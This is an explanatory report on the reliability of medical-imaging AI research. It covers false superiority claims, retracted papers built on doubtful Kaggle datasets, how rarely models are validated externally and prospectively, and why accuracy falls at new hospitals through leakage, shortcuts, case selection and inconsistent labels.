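The team then estimated the probability of a false claim, which is the chance that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, given the published scores. For classifiers, this depends on the images that only one of the two methods gets right, because the other images don't separate them. Let *x*₁ be the number that only the winner gets right and *x*₂ the number that only the runner-up gets right. If all possible accuracies seem equally plausible beforehand, the probability equals the chance of getting at least *x*₁ + 1 heads in *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

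A hypothetical example shows how much the overlap matters. On a test set of 500 images, a new method gets 400 right and an old one gets 395, so the paper reports accuracies of 80% and 79%.

| Both right | Only the new method right | Only the old method right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 | 5 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 375 | 25 | 20 | 23% |
| 335 | 65 | 60 | 33% |
| 295 | 105 | 100 | 36% |

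The published scores are the same in every row. In the first row, the new method is right on every image the old one got right, plus five more, which is good evidence of progress. In the last row, the two methods disagree on 205 images and the new one is right on five more of them than the old one, which is very weak evidence. Authors rarely report how many images both methods got right, so the team estimated it by running five kinds of network on twelve imaging tasks. In the median case, both networks were right on 67% of the images, as in the third row.

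On this estimate, the probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of 43 classification papers and 53% of 131 segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The estimate excludes the other papers because they lacked a separate test set, the necessary scores or a stated test size.

The 5% threshold is strict, since a paper with a 10% probability of a false claim is still nine times as likely to be right as wrong about which method is better. The share of papers above 30% is more worrying, because the highest possible value is 50%, where the ranking is no better than chance.

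The estimated probability of a false claim is probably too high for very accurate classifiers. Two methods that score 95% and 94% must both be right on at least 89% of the images, so the assumed overlap of 67% is impossible. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, here 89%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real networks often do, because some images are hard for all of them. With 500 test images, an overlap of 89% gives a 25% probability of a false claim. If the two methods shared 15 errors, the probability would be 16%, which is still far above 5%. The team also repeated its analysis with higher and lower overlaps and reached the same overall conclusion.

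In segmentation, the usual score is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the software's outline overlaps the expert's. The probability of a false claim is

*F*( √*n* × (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂) ),

where *n* is the number of test images, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the mean scores of the winner and the runner-up, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, *r* is the correlation between their scores and *F* is the cumulative Student *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Take 62 images, a lead of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.2 for each method and a correlation of 0.67. The result is about 32%. A higher correlation lowers it, for the same reason as with the classifiers: when both methods struggle on the same images, a small but steady lead is more convincing.

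Supporting a lead of 0.01 would take at least eight times the median number of test images for classifiers, and about ten times for segmentation. If a claimed lead is false, the highest score in a results table gives a conference referee little evidence about which method a hospital should prefer. It doesn't mean that the software misses disease, since the new method may be just as good as the old one. *False Promises* includes charts that let referees estimate the approximate risk of a false claim from the test size and the margin alone. Manuscripts often include both numbers, so referees could catch this fault without extra data.

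### Retracted papers built on photographs of faces

In December 2025, The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reported that the publisher was withdrawing 38 papers and book chapters describing attempts to train neural networks to tell autistic children from others by their faces. The work used a collection of more than 2,900 photographs, half of them labelled autistic. A retired engineer had assembled it in 2019 by downloading pictures from websites about autism, then posted it on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data.

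Nobody had confirmed the children's diagnoses, so the labels were not a usable reference standard. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, not from faces. The children or their parents had probably never agreed to the use of the pictures in research. One of the retracted papers had reported an accuracy of 91%. That figure could be correct without showing that the network could detect autism, because a network can learn to recognise the kind of photograph that appears on autism websites.

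The faults were discovered by accident. Springer Nature was about to investigate one paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, reported another for its "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. Both papers used the same photographs, and the publisher then searched its catalogue for more.

Kaggle had already removed the collection in 2022 for breaking its terms of service, but its creator put the files on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies. The publisher Frontiers had also retracted a paper by Hosseini and colleagues that diagnosed autism from face photographs found on Kaggle. According to the notice, *Retraction*, an outside expert found after complaints that the study's design could not justify its conclusions.

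Springer Nature had nearly finished its retractions by March 2026, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached expressions of concern (formal warnings to readers) to 25 articles. Elsevier and PLOS had retracted other papers, but dozens elsewhere still carried no notice.

A similar case followed within months. A paper in *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, described a model for detecting strokes from photographs of faces. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) showed that one of the model's two training sets, also from Kaggle, included pictures of George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Many of the other pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by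 stroke, so a model trained on them would learn to mistake that condition for a stroke. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026.

Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, told Kaggle that the stroke pictures were scientifically worthless, but Kaggle left them up. He then traced four of them to a Canadian dental journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Kaggle took the collection down after the journal complained about copyright. At least two papers published in 2026 have used the same photographs.

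Barnett and his doctoral student Alexander Gibson had found the problem in two Kaggle tables of patient data on stroke and diabetes. The tables contain no images, but they show how widely doubtful data can spread. Unlike real hospital records, they had thousands of duplicated patients and almost no missing values. Barnett and Gibson found 124 published papers with models based on the tables, and 86 review articles had cited those papers. Barnett told Retraction Watch that there was "a kind of laundering effect there."

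Gibson, White and colleagues posted their evidence as a medRxiv preprint in February 2026, and it led journals to retract several peer-reviewed papers before the preprint had itself passed review. BMC Medicine has since published it as *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. By July, journals had retracted seven articles that used the tables, according to the researchers' university, QUT (2026).

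### Why referees miss these faults

A referee usually works to a deadline from a manuscript and perhaps a supplement. Privacy rules restrict the sharing of patients' scans, and many teams don't release their code. The referee may read that a team used 80% of its images for training and 20% for testing, but can't check whether the same patient appears in both sets. *False Promises* lists other faults that readers can't see in a finished paper. A team may adjust the brightness of all its images together before splitting them, so that information about the test images reaches the model. Or it may try many versions of the model on the same test images and publish the best.

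That second habit can produce an impressive margin by luck alone. If twenty versions of a model all had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would score about 83% on 500 images. Real versions share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The paper would include only the best version's score, and the referee would have no way to learn about the other nineteen.

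Lack of data doesn't explain why referees missed the problem with the face photographs, which anyone could download. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, did so after hearing of one of the autism papers and saw the problem at once. Gibson found the stroke paper by typing "Kaggle" and "stroke" into Google Scholar. The referees either didn't open the collection or didn't think its origin was their concern. Tim Kersjes, who heads research integrity at Springer Nature, pointed out that many of the autism papers had appeared in computer science journals and conferences, where people may be less alert to consent and privacy than in psychiatry or paediatrics. A referee in computer science may also treat the data as given and judge only the network.

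Previous publication makes this worse, because researchers can cite earlier papers to defend the data. When Gibson and Barnett criticised one of the papers that used the tables, an author replied by listing 25 other articles based on the same data. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not explain where the data came from. In July, researchers justified using the stroke table in a new preprint on the grounds that more than 100 papers had already used it. They took that figure from work in which Barnett had counted the papers to warn against the data.

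Full reporting would help only if somebody checked what was reported. Hosseini and colleagues stated that their photographs came from Kaggle, which is the sort of disclosure a checklist asks for. Any reader could then check the source, but the paper was still published.

Peer review also has little influence on how demanding a model's test is. Phuntsho and colleagues found that published and preprint-only papers used external validation at nearly the same rate.

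### What editors and publishers say has changed

In AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026), Kahn, who edits *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described research on AI in radiology as more rigorous and reproducible than it used to be. Suhny Abbara, editor-in-chief of *Radiology*, told the same site in *Suhny Abbara talks AI in scientific publishing* (2026) that editors must adapt to AI while still insisting on transparent methods and reproducible results. He also thinks that people, not software, must judge whether research is new and important.

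These are the impressions of two well-placed people, not measurements, and better manuscripts don't necessarily mean stricter review. In an earlier talk, *Guiding the Future of AI Science in Radiology*, Kahn urged researchers to use reporting guidelines and to catch problems such as data leakage before publication.

The retractions don't contradict him, because standards can rise at specialist journals while staying low at others. Kahn and Abbara run specialist journals whose editors know medical images well, while the face papers came out mainly in general and computer science outlets. Sivanesan and colleagues also found a link between completeness and impact factor, which suggests that the scrutiny behind the label "peer-reviewed" varies a good deal between journals.

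Springer Nature has acted mostly after publication. It audited its own catalogue for the autism photographs and alerted other publishers to them. Its automatic filters look for problems such as plagiarism and missing trial numbers, but a spokesperson said they can't catch a sham collection of images. Kersjes expects editors and referees to do that, although they missed the problem in all 38 publications.

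Nobody yet knows how many other datasets have the same faults. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the ones it has already examined are unusual.

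## How often are the models tested on patients from other hospitals?

In most large reviews, between a fifth and a third of the studies tested their model on data from outside the source of its training images. Far fewer ran the model on new patients as they arrived. Several of these reviews accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so preprints can't explain the shortage of such tests. Accuracy usually falls in external tests, and in about a quarter of cases it falls a lot.

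### Reviews of studies published up to 2020

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (2019) reviewed studies from January 2012 to June 2019 that compared deep learning (neural networks with many layers) with health professionals in detecting disease from images. Of the 31,587 records found in four databases, 82 studies qualified. Twenty-five of them (30%) included an external test, and 14 of those 25 tested the model and the professionals on the same sample. In the 69 studies with enough data to calculate accuracy, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

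Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, covered nearly the same years but accepted only peer-reviewed studies that compared a model with at least one expert. They found 81 non-randomised studies, nine of them prospective. In six of those nine, the software ran in a working clinical pathway. Seven of the 81 papers suggested that their algorithm was ready for clinical use, but only two of those seven algorithms had been tested prospectively in a real clinic.

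Most of the tests were also small. The median test set had 337 cases, and the median number of experts compared with the AI was four. In tests with a yes-or-no diagnosis, a median of 44% of cases had the disease, many times the rate in a typical screening programme. Even so, 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to the clinicians.

Nagendran and colleagues also searched trial registries and found ten randomised trials of deep learning in imaging, two of which had published results. In one, 1,058 patients had a colonoscopy with or without software that alerted doctors when it detected a polyp. Doctors found adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients examined with the software and 20% of those examined without it.

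The other trial had less favourable results. It compared a cataract program with senior consultants in 350 children at eye clinics in China. The program diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, against 99% for the consultants, although it had reached 98% in an earlier test without randomisation. Its treatment advice (operate or wait) was 71% accurate, down from 93% in the earlier test, while the consultants' was 97% accurate. The program was faster, taking 2.8 minutes per diagnosis instead of 8.5, and families were slightly more satisfied with it.

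Studies that compare software with doctors are probably more ambitious than the average paper. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 radiology papers on deep learning from 2015 to 2019, whether or not they made that comparison. Its reviewers classed 98% of them as retrospective. At least 77 (14%) included an external test.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, reviewed 503 peer-reviewed studies published up to January 2020 and pooled the results for three parts of the body. The AUCs ran from 0.933 to 1 for eye disease, from 0.864 to 0.937 for lung nodules and lung cancer, and from 0.868 to 0.909 for breast cancer. A perfect AUC of 1 is less plausible in a clinic than on a curated set of images. Many of the studies had no external test, and the team warned that this may have inflated the figures. The studies also varied widely,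 and one on early diabetic eye disease had a test set of 12 scans.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent survey, *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* (2025), is an umbrella review covering 158 systematic reviews of AI for detecting cancer in scans and other non-invasive images. Its search ran to June 2024 and excluded reviews that existed only as preprints.

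The reviewers rated 139 pooled findings with GRADE, a standard system for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. GRADE lowers the rating when the underlying studies are prone to bias, have inconsistent results, address a slightly different question, are too small or seem to have been published selectively. The reviewers rated seven findings as high certainty, 52 as moderate, 65 as low and 15 as very low. For the 58% rated low or very low, the true accuracy could be quite different from the pooled figure.

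Certainty was rated moderate for 14 of 20 findings on head and neck cancers, but low for six of eight on lung cancer. In the reviews of prostate cancer, the accuracy of individual classifiers ranged from 29.7% to 100%, so a hospital could learn very little about any one product from an average.

The same team rated 127 of the 158 reviews as high quality. This is consistent with the poor GRADE ratings, because a careful review of weak studies still yields weak evidence. Only 49 of the reviews (31%) included papers that used both internal and external validation. A review counted even if only a few of its papers did this, so the share of individual studies could be much lower.

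*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, a preprint from November 2026, sorts 1,063 studies by the furthest stage they reached, though not all of the models read images. Most studies (679, or 64%) stopped after building a model, and 332 (31%) went on to external or temporal validation. A further 34 released a usable tool, such as a web application, 15 evaluated the model prospectively in a clinic, and three reported regulatory clearance or routine use. None measured the model's effect on patient care after a hospital adopted it.

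The number of studies testing medical AI in real clinical settings has grown. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* used language software to screen 296,499 articles from 1998 to 2024. The software identified 6,188 on models for clinical decision support and classed the models in 510 of those (8%) as validated in real clinical settings. The yearly number of these validation studies rose from one in 2000 to 140 in 2023. These figures are approximate because software did the sorting, and they include models that use no images. In 339 of the 510 studies, data on the patients or the model's performance were incomplete.

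### Has the share with external validation risen?

The table below includes two reviews of single tasks. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* covers a layered form of mammography, and *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* covers magnified photographs of a common skin cancer. The table also includes a preprint on prenatal scans, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), the review of brain tumour MRI, and the count of foundation models by Phuntsho and colleagues. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

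| Review | Period covered | Studies | External validation | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* | 2012–2019 | 82 | 25 (30%) | – |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 81 | at least 24 (30%) | 9 (11%) |
| *Radiology artificial intelligence* | 2015–2019 | 535 | at least 77 (14%) | at most 2% |
| *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* | 2011–2024 | 15 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
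| *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* | 2017–2025 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 1 (8%) |
| *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* | to 2024 or later | 213 | 40 (19%) | – |
| Phuntsho and colleagues | 2023–2026 | 705 | 173 (25%) | – |
| *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* | review posted in 2026 | 78 | 27 (35%) | – |
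| *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* | review posted in 2026 | 1,063 | 332 (31%), including temporal tests | 15 (1%) |

These rows are not strictly comparable, mainly because reviewers define an external test differently. Nagendran and colleagues counted 35 studies that used a separate dataset. The data came from another region in 19 studies, another period in 11, and both in five. If only data from another region count as external, 24 of the 81 studies (30%) had an external test. If data from another period also count, 35 did (43%). Both percentages could be somewhat low, because the breakdown covers only 72 of the 81 studies.

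The same problem affects the brain tumour figure. Most of the 40 studies in that row only tested on a different public benchmark, so fewer than 20 of the 213 (under 10%) tested a model across independent hospitals. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* that papers use the word in more than one sense. A reviewer who relies on the label may therefore count a tuning set as a test set.

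"Prospective" is just as ambiguous. A team can recruit patients prospectively, store their scans and run the model months later, which is a weaker test than producing results as patients arrive. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026), an audit of models that combine several kinds of data, found 16 studies that had recruited patients prospectively, but none that had generated its predictions prospectively.

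The reviews also cover different kinds of research. Outlining organs and tumours was the most common task in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, at 39% of papers, whereas Nagendran and colleagues excluded such work. Some rows include only 13 or 15 studies, so a single paper changes the percentage by seven or eight points. The two reviews that report 30% cover almost the same years and probably many of the same papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

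The share tested on patients from other hospitals may have risen, but the evidence is weak. The least selective count for 2015 to 2019 gives at least 14%, while the three large or medium-sized imaging reviews from recent years give 19%, 25% and 35%. These figures are consistent with either a gradual rise or no rise, since 14% is a minimum and the mix of tasks has changed.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a review of 91 studies published in 2025, is more optimistic. Its reviewers saw growing use of data from several hospitals and of external validation, though many papers still neglected calibration and comparison with clinicians. But the review can't measure a trend because it covers only one year of studies. A firm answer would require one team to apply the same definition of external validation to the same kind of study each year.

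Prospective testing shows no sign of a rise. The highest share in the table, 11%, comes from one of the oldest reviews.

### How far accuracy falls

The best measurement comes from Yu and colleagues (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They searched PubMed for peer-reviewed studies, published from January 2015 to April 2021, that reported both an internal and an external result for the same algorithm, and found 83 studies of 86 algorithms. The differences between internal and external results are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 counts as 0.05.

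| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| No decrease | 16 (19%) |
| Decrease of less than 0.05 | 28 (33%) |
| Decrease of 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 (24%) |
| Decrease of 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) |

Seventy of the 86 algorithms scored lower in external tests than in internal ones. If the differences were due only to chance, about half would have scored lower, and the odds against a split this lopsided would be well over a million to one. So the drop is real, though for the median algorithm it was smaller than 0.05.

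AUC makes these differences look smaller than they are. When a healthy patient is paired with a diseased one, a model with an AUC of 0.90 ranks the healthy patient as more likely to have the disease in 10 of every 100 pairs. At 0.85 it makes this mistake in 15 pairs, or 50% more, and at 0.80 in 20, or twice as many.

Yu and colleagues found no link between how far performance fell and any characteristic of the studies. Neither the size of the training dataset nor the number of hospitals it came from made a statistically significant difference, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. The team also warned against treating a higher external score as proof that a model generalizes well.

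The publisher's summary of *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* lists other weaknesses in the data. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures of performance, so the team could not average their results. External datasets were typically smaller than internal ones, which makes the result for any one algorithm noisy. Publication bias is also possible. Researchers whose model performed much worse at a second hospital may not have published the result, in which case the true drops in performance are larger than reported.

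Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed newer studies, from January 2022 to June 2025. Their search terms already required external validation or multicentre data, yet they rejected 211 of the 318 records they screened because the study had no external test. They included six studies, all of CT or MRI. Four of these reported AUC on both internal and external data, and it was lower on the external data by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. The review's median fall of about 0.03 is based on only these four values, so it is a rough guide at best. The review also has at least one error, describing a model for MRI of the nasopharynx as a detector of prostate cancer.

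In the fetal ultrasound review, the median drop in accuracy was 0.064, and the drop was between 0.031 and 0.118 in the middle half of the studies. The review has not been peer reviewed and covers only the narrow task of recognising which standard view of the fetus a scan shows, but its median is similar in size to the figure from Yu and colleagues.

A much larger estimate, a median AUC fall of 0.09 across 100 studies, deserves little weight. It comes from *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a preprint posted in July. According to the paper, the PubMed search returned exactly 100 records, all of which qualified. Suleman and colleagues, who had a similar question, kept six out of 342. The preprint also reports the same median for eye photographs, chest X-rays and CT, with almost identical spreads, and results from real studies seldom agree so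 closely.

### Specificity can fall further than AUC

One of the six studies reviewed by Suleman and colleagues covered software for detecting neck fractures on CT. When the developers tested the software on older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That would mean 30 false alarms instead of 6 for every 100 patients without a fracture. If 5% of the patients scanned had a fracture, the positive predictive value would fall from about 43% to about 13%. The external sample was small, and half of its cases had a fracture, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

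The cancer umbrella review includes a similar example, a meta-analysis of AI for liver cancer. Pooled specificity was 92% on internal tests and 84% on external ones, while sensitivity was 84% to 85% on both. At those specificities, false alarms would double from 8 to 16 per 100 healthy people. This is weaker evidence than a paired comparison because the external estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 72% to 91%) and the two specificities come from different sets of studies.

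Specificity can rise at a second site while sensitivity falls. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT gained four points of specificity at the second site and lost more than four points of sensitivity, but its AUC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed the shift from false positives to false negatives.

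### What the measured fall leaves out

Part of the fall may come from harder cases. A 2019 review by Liu and colleagues found that internal validation overestimates the accuracy of both health professionals and algorithms, according to Radiology Business. Doctors have not been fitted to the training images, so a lower score on outside images suggests that those images were more difficult or their labels less reliable. This is a good reason to have clinicians read the external images too. If the model drops by eight points and the doctors by six, the model has fallen only two points relative to them. Only 14 of the 82 studies in the review made such a comparison on an external sample.

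These measurements describe models whose developers chose to run an external test and published the result. In most reviews, two-thirds or more of the models never had such a test, so any fall in their performance is unmeasured. Teams that expected a poor result had reason to skip the test, so the untested models could easily do worse than the 86 that Yu and colleagues examined.

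## Why does accuracy fall outside the data a model was built on?

Several faults can make a model's accuracy fall in an external test, and they often occur together. Some inflate the internal score, so the model was never as good as it looked. Others leave the internal score accurate for the original hospital but make the model less accurate at a new one. A careful reader can spot many of these faults in a paper's description of where the images came from and how the team divided them into training and test sets.

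### Leakage between training and test images

Many patients contribute more than one image, such as a front and a side X-ray, repeat X-rays during a hospital stay, or the hundreds of slices in a CT scan. Suppose a team shuffles all its images and sends 80% to training and 20% to testing, and each patient has four. A given test image has three siblings, and each sibling has a 0.2 chance of landing in the test set as well. The chance that all three do so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is therefore 99.2%. In general, with *k* images per patient and a test share *t*, it is

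1 − *t*^(*k* − 1),

which gives 80% even when each patient has only two images.

A network can recognise a patient from the shape of the ribs or a pacemaker and repeat the label it saw in training. Suppose a model would get 80% of new patients right, but recognises the patient in half of the test images for which the training set has another image of the same person. Those recognised images make up 49.6% of the test set. If the model gets all of them right and 80% of the rest, the reported accuracy is about 90%. At a hospital whose patients were not in the training set, it would be 80%.

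Splitting the data by patient prevents this leakage, because all of a patient's images then go to the same side of the split. Warning signs in a paper include a random split of "images" or "slices" and tables that give the number of images but not the number of patients. Leakage can also occur through augmentation, in which developers make extra training examples by rotating, cropping or brightening the originals. If they do this before the split, an altered copy of a test image can end up in the training set. Combining public collections carries the same risk, because two of them may contain the same image under different file names.

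### Shortcuts in pneumonia detection

Training rewards a network for correct answers, regardless of which image features it uses to reach them. If a feature unrelated to the disease predicts the labels more easily than signs of the disease do, the network will tend to use that feature. This is called shortcut learning, and two experiments on chest X-rays show how it happens.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and reserved the Indiana images for external testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test data, so leakage cannot explain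 the results.

| Training images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the estimates were imprecise.

Most of the apparent advantage of the model trained on both sites came from scoring it on patients from both hospitals together. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the models trained at a single site. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the label.

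A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would still score well on the joint test set, where roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. If someone draws one pneumonia case and one other X-ray at random, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in about 74% of draws, and the program ranks them correctly. In about 25% of draws both come from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half. The program's score is therefore 0.74 + 0.125, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

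Their networks could easily tell the hospitals apart. One trained for the purpose correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have prevented this, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Differences in image processing or file compression may explain this.

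To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the team drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
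| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in a sample, the better the model did internally. Only the model built on the balanced sample performed as well in Indiana as it did internally. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to rank the five models, but the gap between internal and external results was significant for all four unbalanced samples. A developer who compared only the internal scores would have picked the model with the lowest external score.

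### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

The balanced sample was possible because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. Many early COVID-19 datasets took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested the effect of this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

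"AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal" tested networks on two datasets. The first was built in the same way as those behind several well-known models, combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online collection, many cropped from journal figures, with 112,120 NIH X-rays taken before the disease existed. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain and combined 1,596 images from COVID-19 patients with 96,270 from an earlier archive. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Training on the second and testing on the first produced a similar gap, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Neither a simpler network nor a different labelling scheme closed the gap.

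The team then looked for the features the networks were using. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The team swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When the team instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. The test shows that a marker can decide the result, but it used a single pair of images, so it does not measure how often this happens.

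Standard remedies for shortcuts fail when the outcome and the data source match perfectly, according to Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington computer science school where the team works (Allen School, 2021). If every positive image has one style of marker and every negative image has another, a network cannot learn from the data that the marker is irrelevant.

An external test will not catch every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well at new hospitals. If sicker patients everywhere are more likely to have the X-ray taken in bed, a model can rely on beam direction and stay accurate at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the clearer example of collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays with that label show a tube. A model that detects tubes could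 score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Some researchers now test datasets for shortcuts before anybody trains a diagnostic model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can respond to only one irrelevant feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates the COVID-19 images from the rest better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. Those three might still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

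### Hard cases that never entered the study

The quickest way to build a dataset is to collect images from people known to have the disease and from people known to be healthy, which epidemiologists call case-control sampling. This tends to leave out people with early or mild disease and people with another illness that looks similar, the patients doctors would most want help diagnosing.

A model's sensitivity can fall when it is used on patients with milder disease. For example, a hypothetical model that detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones would have a sensitivity of 88% in a study where 80% of the cases are severe, but 67% in a clinic where only 20% are severe, even though its detection rates for mild and severe cases are the same in both places. Specificity can also fall if the study tested the model on healthy volunteers, because people with heart failure or another infection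 are harder to distinguish from patients with the disease.

Images taken from journal articles make this worse, since authors tend to publish striking examples. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether such selection could explain their results. The positives in their first dataset probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish patients had tested positive by swab or blood test and might have had normal lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of the disease. The gap remained, so selective sampling was not the main cause in this case.

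Better studies can have this fault too. Of the twelve COVID-19 papers that Born and colleagues rated most mature, one reported an AUC of 0.95 for telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia on CT, but its COVID-19 patients came from China and its other pneumonia patients from the United States. Another included people who had tested positive but whose CT scans looked normal, and its system identified 68% of them. A paper should describe how it recruited patients, because diagnosing everyone who arrives with a cough over six months is much harder than telling 500 confirmed cases from 500 healthy controls.

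### Labels that mean different things

A model learns to reproduce its labels, including their mistakes. If two hospitals define pneumonia differently, a model that follows the first hospital's definition perfectly will be less accurate at the second.

Zech and colleagues used chest X-rays from three sites that were labelled in different ways. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand. NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports and trained a program to label the rest, counting an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This looser rule may explain part of the high pneumonia rate there. None of the three sites confirmed the disease with laboratory tests, and a chest X-ray cannot establish pneumonia without the patient's symptoms.

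Accuracy can fall when the diagnostic labels are stricter. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compared how well four standard networks sorted children's X-rays from a widely used public set, collected in Guangzhou, into normal, bacterial and viral. The team repeated the experiment on images from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors had based the diagnosis on laboratory identification of the germ as well as on the X-ray and symptoms. They scored the networks by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. For one network, the average score fell by 0.19 and the score for viral pneumonia fell by 0.32. The two hospitals also differ in patients and equipment, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Still, the large drop for viral pneumonia suggests that the public scores are weak evidence of whether a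 network can tell a virus from a bacterium.

A more recent model trained on the Guangzhou images did well on the easier task of telling pneumonia from normal lungs. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*, from April 2026, reports 93% accuracy on a separate public collection. This is better evidence than a score on held-out Guangzhou images, but the result cannot show which features the model used. The paper's comparison with 13 earlier models uses figures published by their developers, which come from different test sets.

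### New scanners, new patients and old thresholds

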